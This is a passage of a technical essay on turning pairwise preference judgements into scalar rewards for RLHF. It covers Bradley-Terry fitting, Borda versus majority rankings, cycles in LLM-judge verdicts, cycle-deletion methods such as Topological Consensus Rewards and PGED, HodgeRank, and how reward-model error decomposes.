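If there are no ties and no cycles, comparing each response with an anchor never reverses a preference. But it gives only three different rewards, so two responses that both beat the anchor get the same one. Repeating the comparisons can separate them, because under Bradley-Terry the probability of beating the anchor rises with the reward, but this takes many comparisons when the anchor's reward is far from theirs. For example, two responses whose rewards are 3 and 4 above the anchor's beat it 95% and 98% of the time, and the better one beats the other 73%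 of the time. Detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 290 comparisons of each response with the anchor, or about 15 comparisons of the two with each other.

Song and colleagues' own method uses the comparisons earlier, to train a judge model that reads one response at a time and writes a critique and a score. For each pair with a known preference, the judge generates several scores for each response, and training favours scores that put the preferred response higher. Once trained, the judge scores each response separately, so a group of n responses needs n scores. Because each response has a single score, the resulting ranking can't contain a cycle, although it can still contradict the preferences used to train the judge.

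### Fitting a Bradley-Terry model

A Bradley-Terry fit picks the rewards that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood. The fit maximises the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons, where σ is the logistic function. At the maximum, the following holds for every response X:

number of wins of X = sum over Y of n(X, Y) × σ(r(X) − r(Y))

Here n(X, Y) is the number of times the judge compared X with Y. The fitted model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each response as that response actually had. Elo ratings settle at the same solution if the update steps are small.

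Zeng and colleagues state that the best-fitting reward is unique once we know the reward of one reference action, which is true only if a finite best fit exists. L. R. Ford's 1957 condition for this is that however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to follow arrows from any item to any other.

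Acyclic data always violate this condition, because a path from X to Y and back would be a cycle. If the only comparison is between A and B, and the judge always prefers A, no finite reward gap matches that preference, so the rewards move apart forever. In a larger acyclic group, raising the reward of an unbeaten response that has won at least once always improves the fit.

The problem shows up quickly in a standard algorithm, which Liu and colleagues use as one of their baselines. It gives every response a strength of 1 and then repeatedly replaces each strength with

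(number of wins) / (sum over the other responses of 1 / (own strength + other's strength))

The reward is the logarithm of the strength. Every acyclic group contains a response that beats no other. That response's strength becomes 0 at the first step, so its reward becomes minus infinity. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a reward model, makes this problem harder to notice. For a single pair with freely adjustable rewards, each doubling of the training time adds only about 0.69 to the gap between the two rewards. Training therefore stops at finite rewards, but their size depends on how long it ran.

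Ties can keep the fitted rewards finite. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, it works like an arrow in both directions. In our group of five, we can then go from A to B to C, and back to A through the tie. The best fit gives rewards of 1.35 for B, 0.87 for A and 0 for the rest. If we drop the ties, the rewards grow without limit.

The other remedy is regularisation, which penalises large rewards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss, which guarantees exactly one solution. This penalty shrinks the rewards and can also change their order. Take the group of five without its ties. When λ is very large, all rewards stay near zero and the model predicts close to 50% for every comparison. Each win then pushes a reward up about as much as each loss pushes it down, so the rewards are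 nearly proportional to net wins, and B gets a higher reward than A. When λ is 0.1, the fit gives A 2.2, B 1.0 and the others −1.1, which matches all four preferences. If the loss is summed over the four comparisons, the order of A and B flips at λ ≈ 1.2.

### When the fit overrules the majority

More data doesn't guarantee the right order either. Suppose a large panel prefers A to B 51% of the time, B to C 99% of the time and A to C 51% of the time. The majorities rank A first, then B, then C, with no cycle. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 1.47, A 0.78 and C 0. It predicts that A beats B only 33% of the time.

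Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the reversal by proving that Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by their Borda count, the average probability of winning against the other responses. (In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, which produces the same order.) B wins 74% of its comparisons on average, A wins 51% and C wins 25%. B ranks first because its large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

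The proof uses the equation for predicted wins. Suppose X has a higher Borda count than Y, but the fit gives X a reward no higher than Y's. Since σ is increasing, the model predicts at most as many wins for X as for Y. But predicted and actual wins are equal at the best fit, and X has more actual wins, which is a contradiction. Adding the penalty on squared rewards doesn't remove the contradiction. The theorem assumes that every response can have its own reward and that all pairs are equally likely to come up. The fit can also deviate from Borda if some pairs come up more often than others.

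Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda count (*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, 2025). In our example that is B, even though A is the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each of the others. The same thing happens with the five labellers from the previous section. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same rankings with colours as the options, and counts 7 pairwise wins for the colour that corresponds to A there and 6 for the majority's favourite.

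Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its average percentile across the labellers' own rankings, so combining opinions this way ignores how much is at stake. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, which lowers the reward for the information that poorer students need most. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

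They also test the theorem on artificial data in which each response has a number *a* between 0 and 1. If *a* is below 0.8, every labeller values the response at *a*. If *a* is 0.8 or more, half the labellers value it at 2*a* and the other half at 0, so its average value is still *a*. The fitted rewards closely follow the Borda count rather than the average value. By our calculation, a divisive response with an average value of 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as a response that every labeller values at 0.4.

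The fit ranks responses by their average value if labellers' departures from that average are random, independent and have the same distribution for every response, and if small departures are possible. Using the Borda count is therefore harmless when disagreement is noise of this kind, but when labellers differ systematically it becomes a choice about whose preferences count.

### Can the fit be repaired?

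A simple repair is to take the majority verdict on each pair before fitting anything. The panel's 51%, 99% and 51% then become three plain wins. A has two wins, B one and C none, and every method in the table except the anchor ranks them correctly. Dong and colleagues report a related theorem by Xiao and others, under which RLHF's ranking agrees with the majority preferences if a single labeller judges each pair. Both results hold because one verdict per pair, without ties, leaves only plain wins. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as a 99% majority. The record is also acyclic again, so the Bradley-Terry fit needs regularisation.

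Dong and colleagues also credit Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, with a reweighted loss that makes the fit respect both unanimous and majority preferences. The revised version of that paper, however, leaves reweighting to future work and proves that the fit can still go against majority preferences in the idealised setting it studies.

Hollender and Kraiczy start from linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a response's features. Linear rewards make the problem worse than in our example. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the fitted reward can violate majority preferences even when every pair is compared equally often. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, the paper also shows that the fitted reward can rank A below B when everybody prefers A. That can't happen with unrestricted rewards and equal comparisons,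 because A has the higher Borda count.

Hollender and Kraiczy trace the failure to a limit on the size of the reward's weights. Suppose a single labeller scores each response as half its first feature plus its second. Response a has the features (1, 0), b has (0, 0) and c has (−0.01, 0.01), so the labeller slightly prefers c to b. A linear reward is then fitted with a weight vector of length 1. Nearly all the improvement in fit comes from the two comparisons that involve a, because their feature differences are about 70 times larger. The fit therefore puts almost all its weight on the first feature and ranks b above c, although the only labeller prefers c. When several labellers disagree, their disagreement penalises large weights, which has a similar effect even without an explicit limit.

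A more flexible reward model may not fix the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. But a linear fit respects every unanimous preference if the feature differences between compared responses have the same length and point in all directions equally often, provided at least two labellers differ. If the lengths vary with direction, this guarantee can fail. Developers can rescale the differences to equalise their lengths, but covering all directions evenly is harder in a feature space with thousands of dimensions.

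Hollender and Kraiczy also question whether a reward should follow the majority. If 51% of labellers want one direction and 49% want another, strict majority rule gives the first group everything, and a swing of two percentage points reverses the outcome. In many applications a compromise may be better. We find this persuasive for matters of taste, but less so if the 51% are right about a fact.

Sun and colleagues argue that a learned reward only needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, so the exact Bradley-Terry probabilities don't matter. As an alternative, they propose training any standard binary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, given that response alone. The classifier's output serves as the reward.

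This justifies using Bradley-Terry when a true reward exists and judges err less often as the gap widens. A better response then wins more often against every opponent, so it also has a higher average win rate. But the classifier doesn't solve the problem of the 51% majority. Because it never sees the opponent, it learns each response's average win rate, which is the Borda count, so it also ranks B above A. Sun and colleagues' assumptions exclude this case, because if A is at least as good as B, and B beats C 99% of the time, A should beat C at least 99% of the time, not 51%. The members of a panel that produces these numbers probably want different things, since their judgments aren't noisy observations of one reward.

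## What can be done when the preferences contain cycles?

Scalar rewards cannot match every preference in a cycle, so any method of assigning them must contradict at least one preference. One approach removes preferences until no cycle is left. Another keeps them all and searches for the rewards that contradict them least. Developers can also combine preferences from several judges before using either approach.

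### How often do AI judges produce cycles?

In *Taming the Judge*, the first version of *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often judges' preferences contain cycles. They used RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with one preferred response and three rejected ones. Each judge compared all six pairs in each group of four responses, and they counted the groups with at least one cycle. The rate averaged 4.9% across judges, with a maximum of 6.7%. For the later version, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, and found rates of roughly 5 to 9%. A judge choosing at random would produce a cycle in 62.5% of groups, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts form a ranking.

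Larger groups of responses contain cycles more often. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o compared ten responses to each problem, and its preferences contained cycles in 64% of the groups for programming problems and 38% for mathematics. Ten responses contain 120 triples, while four responses contain only four, so these rates don't mean GPT-4o is a worse judge. If triples were independent (they aren't quite, because they share comparisons), a judge whose preferences formed cycles in 1.7% of triples would produce cycles in about 7% of groups of four and 87% of groups of ten.

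*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) directly counts cyclic triples among long answers to questions. The share of cyclic triples was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are higher than they would be over all triples, because the count leaves out some triples that can't form a cycle, such as those where one answer has already won both of its comparisons.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that cycles are more common among responses of similar quality. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that social choice theorists have long known this about votes. Many cycles may therefore be fairly harmless, because the order of nearly equal responses matters little.

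The prompt also matters. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B several different instructions:

| Instructions to the judge | Accuracy | Groups with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Long list of weighted criteria, avoid ties | 85.7% | 6.7% |
| Two short paragraphs, avoid ties | 84.2% | 6.3% |
| Safety first, then helpfulness; avoid ties | 82.0% | 5.7% |
| Same criteria, but tie whenever in doubt | 76.8% | 2.3% |

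The correlation between accuracy and cycle rate is 0.98, and Liu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which more accurate prompts are also less consistent. We doubt this is much of a dilemma. There are only four prompts, and the last differs from the others mainly in how readily the judge declares a tie. A tie removes an arrow, so it can only prevent cycles. It also counts as a miss in the accuracy figure, which credits the judge only for naming the preferred response as the winner. More ties would therefore lower both numbers even if the judge assessed the responses equally well.

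### Deleting as few verdicts as possible

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. The remaining arrows form an acyclic subgraph, which is a maximum acyclic subgraph if the removed set is as small as possible. By the theorem for finite sets, an order-consistent reward exists for the remaining verdicts.

Finding the smallest set of arrows whose deletion removes every cycle is equivalent to arranging the responses from left to right so that the fewest arrows point left. For any order, deleting the arrows that point left leaves only arrows that point right, which can't form a cycle. Conversely, any acyclic subgraph has an order in which all its arrows point right, so any set of deletions that removes every cycle must include all the left-pointing arrows of some order.

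Checking every possible order soon becomes impractical, because n responses have n! orders. Four responses have 24, ten have about 3.6 million and sixteen have about 21 trillion. One can't simply repair the cycles one at a time, because an arrow may belong to many cycles, and the best arrow to remove from one cycle may not break the others. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists.

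The groups of responses used in training are small enough to find the best order exactly. *Taming the Judge* (Liu et al.) proposes exhaustive search for up to ten responses. A faster method is to find the best order for each small subset and use those results to order larger ones. This takes 1,024 subsets for ten responses and 65,536 for sixteen, which is little computation compared with running a language model 120 times to judge every pair among the sixteen.

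Liu and colleagues' later version nevertheless uses a fast approximation that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993, and so do Hu and colleagues. It builds the order from both ends:

1. If some response beats none of those remaining, remove it and put it in the last free place. Repeat while there are such responses.
2. If some response is unbeaten among those remaining, remove it and put it in the first free place. Repeat again.
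3. If responses remain but neither kind exists, take the one with the most net wins among those remaining, put it in the first free place, and return to step 1.
4. When every response has a place, delete the arrows that point from a later response to an earlier one.

On an acyclic graph, the algorithm never performs step 3 and deletes nothing. Liu and colleagues also describe the heuristic more loosely, as an ordering by net wins. Sorting once by net wins would be a different and worse procedure. In the five-response example from the previous section, it would put B ahead of A and delete the verdict A ≻ B, even though that graph has no cycle.

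For example, the algorithm has to resolve cycles in a group of four if the judge prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, C to D, and D to A.

```
    A → B → C → D → A        (a cycle of four)
    A → C,  B → D            (the two remaining verdicts)
```

Every response has won and lost at least one comparison, so the algorithm goes to step 3. A and B each have two wins and one loss. If the algorithm takes A first, the remaining responses rank as B, C, D, so the full order is A, B, C, D and only D → A points backwards. If it takes B first, A, C and D are left in a cycle. Taking A next gives the order B, A, C, D, with two backward arrows, A → B and D → A. The algorithm would then delete two verdicts when deleting one would have been enough, and would rank B first instead of A.

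Eades and his colleagues guarantee only that the number of deletions is at most half the number of arrows minus a sixth of the number of responses, which allows two deletions here. An exact search would always delete only D → A, because all three cycles in the graph pass through that arrow.

### Why the fewest?

The rule of fewest deletions predates its use in machine learning. A Kemeny ranking, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, contradicts as few of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible. With one verdict per pair and no ties, deleting the smallest feedback arc set produces this ranking. With several judges, we weight each arrow by its margin of victory and break all the cycles by deleting arrows with the smallest possible total weight.

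There is also a statistical reason for it. Suppose that a true order exists and that each verdict agrees with it with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of the whole record is then

p^(number of agreements) × (1 − p)^(number of disagreements)

If p is 0.8, each verdict that changes from agreement to disagreement makes the record four times less probable. For any p above one half, each such change lowers the probability, so the order with the fewest disagreements is the best single guess.

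The most probable order may still be unlikely to be correct. In our group of four, the order A, B, C, D disagrees with one verdict, but six other orders disagree with only two. If p is 0.8 and all orders were equally likely to begin with, A, B, C, D has a 31% probability of being correct.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

Liu and colleagues remove the cycles and compute rewards from the preferences that remain. They first called their method Deconflicted Graph Rewards and later renamed it Topological Consensus Rewards. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses and a judge compares every pair. A program builds a graph of the preferences, leaving out ties, then orders the responses and deletes the preferences that contradict that order. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses in the remaining graph. The training algorithm then normalises the rewards within the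 group as usual to get each response's advantage.

In our example, here is what deleting D → A changes:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net wins before deletion | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Net wins after deletion | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Advantage before deletion | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Advantage after deletion | 1.26 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

Before the deletion, training would push A and B up equally. Afterwards, it pushes A up twice as hard as B. This seems reasonable if D ≻ A was a mistake, since A won its comparison with B.

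Deleting comparisons works less well when the cycle is symmetric. Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The net wins are 3 for A and −1 for each of the others, which fairly describes the judge's preferences. To break the cycle, the method has to delete one of its three comparisons, and all three choices are equally good. If it deletes D's win over B, the rewards become 3, 0, −1 and −2. B then gets a higher reward than D only because of the program's tie-breaking rule, even though the judge preferred D to B. Averaging the rewards over the three possible deletions would make B, C and D equal again, but this only gives back the original net wins.

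The final step, scoring by net wins, can also undo part of the repair. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting scores as free from logical contradictions, but only the graph is guaranteed to be. Deleting an arrow has the same effect as a tie, and, as the previous section showed, net wins can rank an item above one that beat it when there are enough ties. The order-preserving rules from that section would keep every remaining verdict.

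If training groups resemble those in RewardBench 2, the method changes the rewards in fewer than one in ten groups. Liu and colleagues report that training with this method gives better results than training with plain win rates. A later section examines those results.

### Pooling judges before the repair

Hu and colleagues combine preferences from several judges before removing any. The published version of their paper, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026), calls the method PGED, for Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise. Each judge compares every pair of responses in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the response shown first. PGED adds the judges' graphs together, weighting each arrow by its margin, and uses the Eades heuristic to remove a low-weight feedback arc set. It then ranks each response by how many others can be reached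 from it by following arrows.

Pooling judges' preferences helps because the margins show which preference to delete. If three judges all prefer A to B and B to C, but split two to one for C over A, the margins are 3, 3 and 1, so the preference for C over A is the obvious one to delete. In a single judge's cycle, no preference stands out as weakest unless the judge also reports how confident it is. But pooling can also create cycles, as the three equal groups of labellers showed earlier. With one judge from each of those groups, every margin is 1, so none is the obvious one to delete.

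In one set of experiments, the model Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each problem and three small judges picked the best. The average score over five benchmarks was 53.7% when the judges simply voted, 54.9% with a pooled graph, and 56.1% when PGED also deleted the cycles. Deleting the cycles improved the score on every benchmark, by 0.65 to 1.5 percentage points. These differences are small; on the 400-problem mathematics benchmark, the gain is about five more correct answers.

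The comparison may also make deletion look slightly better than it is. All members of a cycle can reach one another, so they reach the same number of responses. If Hu and colleagues ranked the unrepaired graph by the same rule, it would have tied all the responses in a cycle, whereas ranking by net wins would often have separated them.

With a single judge, the gain is less even across benchmarks. When Qwen2-72B judged its own responses, deleting cycles raised the average score by almost two points, but about four fifths of that increase came from one programming benchmark, where the score rose from 61.0% to 68.9%. On the other four benchmarks, the gain was at most one point.

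Replacing the three small judges with three larger ones raised PGED's average from 56.1% to 60.9%, about four times the gain from deleting cycles.

Hu and colleagues also got better results by pooling the judges' preferences before repairing the graph. They used four larger judges to rank 30 models and compared the result with a public leaderboard. The correlation was 0.725 when they pooled first and about 0.67 when they repaired each judge's graph separately and then combined the rankings. They attribute the difference to rankings discarding information about the strength of each preference.

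PGED normally weights every judge equally. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the average only from 56.05% to 56.23%. This isn't surprising, because with the example weights of 0.326, 0.352 and 0.322, any two judges still outvote the third, and the weights mostly affect which arrow in a cycle has the least weight. *Who can we trust?* goes further and estimates how reliable each judge is on each comparison.

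All these comparisons take a lot of computation. Ten responses and three judges require 270 calls if each judge sees every pair in both orders. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that first compares some pairs at random, then the pairs whose outcome seems most uncertain. It scored 54.9% with half of the comparisons.

### What does the recovery theorem guarantee?

Hu and colleagues prove that pooling and exact deletion recover the true graph with high probability if there are enough judges. They assume that each judge reverses each true arrow with the same probability δ, which must be below one half, and that all these errors are independent. For a complete ranking, the probability of recovering every arrow is at least

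1 − 2m × exp(−Nε²/2)

where m is the number of arrows, N is the number of judges and ε = 1/2 − δ. (If some pairs are truly tied, there is a further term.) They call the conditions very mild.

For example, ten responses have 45 arrows between them. If each judge is right 80% of the time, ε is 0.3, and the formula guarantees a 95% chance of full recovery with 167 judges. With three judges, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The majority of three such judges is still right about 90% of the time on each pair, which is useful but far from full recovery.

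Independence seems to be the strongest of the conditions. Language models learn from overlapping texts and often share a bias toward long or confident answers. If all the judges prefer a worse response because it is longer, pooling their preferences increases confidence in the mistake, and adding a hundred more judges with the same bias wouldn't correct it.

### Splitting the verdicts into two parts

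HodgeRank, the method of *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), deletes nothing. It treats each verdict as a measured difference in reward and finds the rewards that fit all the measurements best. Let Y(i, j) be 1 if i beats j, −1 if j beats i, and 0 for a tie. HodgeRank chooses rewards s that add up to zero and minimise

sum over compared pairs of (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j))²

Fitting the rewards s by least squares splits each preference between responses i and j into the reward gap s(i) − s(j) and a remainder. The gaps come from a single set of rewards, so they sum to zero around any loop, and the cyclic part of the preferences is left in the remainders. For each response, the remainders in its favor and those against it add up to the same amount, so they don't indicate which response is better overall.

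The theory further splits the remainder into circulation around triples and circulation that appears only around longer loops. The second kind can occur only if the judge hasn't compared every pair.

With all pairs compared and equal weights, the solution is familiar. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each s(i) is zero, so

sum over j ≠ i of (s(i) − s(j)) = sum over j ≠ i of Y(i, j)

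The right-hand side is i's wins minus its losses. On the left, s(i) appears n − 1 times, and the other rewards add up to −s(i) because all the rewards add up to zero. The left-hand side is therefore (n − 1)s(i) + s(i) = n × s(i), which gives

s(i) = (net wins of i) / n

In this case, HodgeRank is net wins on a different scale, and *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* identifies it with the Borda count. It therefore leads to the same training as net wins and win rate, and has the same problem with ties.

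In our group of four with the cycle, the rewards are 0.25 for A and B and −0.25 for C and D. Here are the two parts of each verdict:

| Verdict | Recorded difference | Gap in reward | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A over D | −1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C over D | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The comparison of A and D has the largest remainder, and it is also the arrow that exact deletion removes. HodgeRank keeps that verdict but shows how badly it fits. The squared gaps sum to 1 and the squared remainders to 5, which together equal the 6 obtained by summing the squares of the original verdicts. By this measure, only a sixth of the judge's information is consistent.

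That fraction isn't zero even for a perfect ranking, so a non-zero remainder doesn't show that the preferences contain a cycle. If A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D, the rewards are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, and the remainder is still a sixth of the total. This happens because HodgeRank treats each win as a gap of exactly 1. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A should be 2 above C, but that win is also recorded as 1. The recorded gaps therefore break the loop condition from the section on Bradley-Terry. With enough repeated comparisons, one could use the log-odds for Y, and the remainder would then measure how far the data depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

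HodgeRank's ranking can differ from that of net wins only when comparisons are missing. Suppose the judge has compared only three pairs and prefers A to B, B to C and D to C. Net wins gives A and D 1 each. HodgeRank gives A 1, B and D 0, and C −1. This is more sensible, because D's only win was over C, which B also beat. The calculation takes time proportional to n³, which is negligible for any group size used in training.

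### Do cycles show where the errors are?

Deleting verdicts is better than an arbitrary tie-break only if the deleted verdicts tend to be wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that they do, again assuming that there is a true order and that each verdict is independently right with probability p.

If each verdict is correct with probability p, a wrong arrow between two responses forms a cycle of three with any given response that lies between them in the true order with probability p², since the other two verdicts only need to be correct. A correct arrow can be part of such a cycle only if at least one of the other two verdicts is wrong, so the probability of a cycle is at most p(1 − p) for each third response. A wrong arrow that spans nearly the whole order therefore belongs to about p² / (p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p) times as many of these cycles as a correct one. This ratio is 4 when p is 0.8 and 9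 when p is 0.9.

The argument depends on the distance. We can count the expected number of cycles of three through an arrow exactly. If the two responses are d places apart in a group of n, it is

- (d − 1)p² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p) for a wrong arrow
- (d − 1)(1 − p)² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p) for a correct arrow

For ten responses and p = 0.8, this gives:

| Places apart | Cycles through a wrong arrow | Cycles through a correct arrow |
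|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 5.12 | 0.32 |

Liu and colleagues' ratio is too low for responses that are far apart in the ranking. For neighbouring responses, the two numbers are equal, so cycles provide no information. If the judge's only mistake is to swap two neighbours, the result is a different ranking with no cycle.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea by simulation. They generated a random true order, reversed each verdict with probability 1 − p, and ran their heuristic. They used groups of 8 to 12 responses and values of p from 0.7 to 0.9, with 1,000 trials for each of the 25 combinations. On average, 85.2% of the deleted arrows were errors, compared with 20.1% of all arrows. This share rose from 76.3% for groups of 8 to 91.6% for groups of 12.

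This is good evidence that the heuristic works when its assumptions hold and the group is large. But the training experiments used smaller groups of four to seven responses. For four responses, listing all 64 possible sets of verdicts shows that, with the best possible deletion and random tie-breaking, a deleted arrow is an error 51% of the time when p is 0.7 and 54% when p is 0.9. Liu and colleagues mention rates of 50 to 70% in practice and recommend at least eight responses.

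Most of the shortfall comes from symmetric cycles. A single wrong preference in a group of four responses can create a cycle in three ways. Two of them produce a cycle of three responses in which each preference is equally likely to be the error, so picking one at random finds the error a third of the time.

In 100 groups of four with p = 0.9, we would expect 60 errors. Deletion removes about 14 of them, along with 12 correct verdicts, and leaves 46. A deleted verdict is five times as likely to be wrong as a random one, so the method does help find errors, but *Taming the Judge* seems to overstate its effect by calling it "purifying" the signal.

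Real judges don't seem to fit the model either. Qwen3-32B was 85.7% accurate under the most accurate prompt. If its errors were independent and equally likely for every pair, a 14.3% error rate would produce cycles in about 34% of groups of four, but only 6.7% of groups had them. Some of the errors were ties, so the rate of wrong choices must be lower, but even a 6% rate would produce cycles in about 16% of groups. An independent error rate of only 2.3% would produce as many cycles as were observed, which suggests that most errors don't appear in a cycle.

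A judge that always prefers the longer response produces no cycles, however often it is wrong, so neither deletion nor HodgeRank can detect its bias. In *Taming the Judge*, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the fewest cycles of the judges tested but poor accuracy. Ties may partly explain this result, but a low cycle rate is clearly not enough to show that a judge is good.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that error rates vary between comparisons and that a judge who weighs several qualities may have circular preferences that aren't mistakes (see the next section). Hu and colleagues infer from their improved scores that most cycles are noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this more directly in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by asking seven open-weight models to compare the same items many times. If choices came from one set of scores plus independent noise,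 and A usually beat B and B usually beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The models violated this rule more than chance would explain, even with the prompt and the order of presentation held fixed.

Two of their four tasks had correct answers, such as which of two cities has more people. On those tasks, the inconsistencies can't all reflect legitimate differences in taste, so at least some must come from the model's systematic errors. Repeating the comparisons would not average these errors away.

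## What is lost when a real cycle is forced into one number?

A scalar reward must contradict at least one preference in every cycle. This does no harm if that preference was a mistake, but some cycles accurately describe what people prefer. In the earlier panel of three equal groups, for example, every labeller is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

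### Cycles within one person

As the story of Mr Jones suggested, a single judge who counts criteria can produce the same pattern. Suppose three responses have these scores:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A judge who picks the response that is better on more qualities will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the judge added up the scores instead, every response would total 6 and there would be no cycle. The cycle comes from counting the qualities on which each response is better and ignoring the size of the gaps.

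Ignoring small differences can have the same effect. Suppose responses A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for accuracy, and 1, 2 and 3 for friendliness. The judge goes by accuracy when two responses differ by two points on it, and otherwise by friendliness. The judge prefers B to A and C to B, because the responses in each pair differ by only one point in accuracy, but prefers A to C, because those differ by two.

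Psychologists have long disputed whether people have circular preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) leave the question open in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

### What the best scalar does with a cycle

For the panel of three groups, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C equal rewards. It predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is two to one. Any slight imbalance in the data then determines which response gets the highest reward.

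Munos and colleagues show this with three types of people. The first type always prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A, and each type chooses at random within the other two pairs. Equal numbers of each type give two-thirds majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the first type instead makes up 30.3% of the population and the other two 34.8% each, B gets the highest reward. A policy that only maximises reward then always answers with B, although people choose A over B 65% of the time. If the first type is slightly more common than the others, the policy always answers with A.

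A cycle further down the ranking does less damage. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on Condorcet cycles, give an example with four responses in which A, B and C form a cycle but D beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. D has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts it first, and only the order of A, B and C is arbitrary.

### Richer features, more visible disagreement

A reward model computes a text's reward from its features (also called its representation or embedding), so it gives the same reward to responses with the same features. Dong and colleagues ask how much of a reward model's error comes from poor features and how much from preferences that no reward could fit.

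They measure the error as excess loss, which is the model's training loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true share of people who prefer X to Y. Call that share p, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs with the same features as X and Y. The penalty for predicting q when the truth is p is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

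The excess loss then splits exactly into two averages over pairs:

excess loss = average of D(p ‖ p̃) + average of D(p̃ ‖ σ(r(X) − r(Y)))

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information lost when the features make different responses look alike. The second term, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce. Richer features shrink the first term, but they also let the model distinguish more responses, and the preferences among those responses may not fit any Bradley-Terry reward.

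In Dong and colleagues' earlier example, with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a model that uses both features can tell all three responses apart, but then it faces the whole two-thirds cycle. Working out the two terms for the best reward with one feature and with both gives:

| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

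(Dong and colleagues draw the two responses independently, so a third of the pairs compare a response with itself and add no loss. For pairs of different responses the loss is 0.057.)

The second feature moves the error from one column to the other and leaves the total unchanged. Adding features can never raise the total for the best possible reward, because the model can still produce the rewards it produced without them. Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal, but the decomposition alone doesn't show this for the largest. If a larger representation does worse, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete fitting, a limit on the size of the rewards, or too little data.

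The trade-off theorem is about lower bounds on the two terms, and the bound on the agreement term is loose. When every majority in a cycle is at least 70%, that bound guarantees nothing unless the features predict the true win probabilities to within about 1.5 percentage points.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (their rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers). As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't tabulate the values, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

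The rising agreement cost doesn't show that the data contain cycles, because acyclic preferences can also have an agreement cost. The acyclic panel from an earlier section, with preferences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, has one of 0.018 per comparison, about a third of that for the two-thirds cycle. In Jester and Sushi, each person's preferences come from their own ratings or ranking and are therefore consistent, so any cycles in those datasets come from pooling people's preferences.

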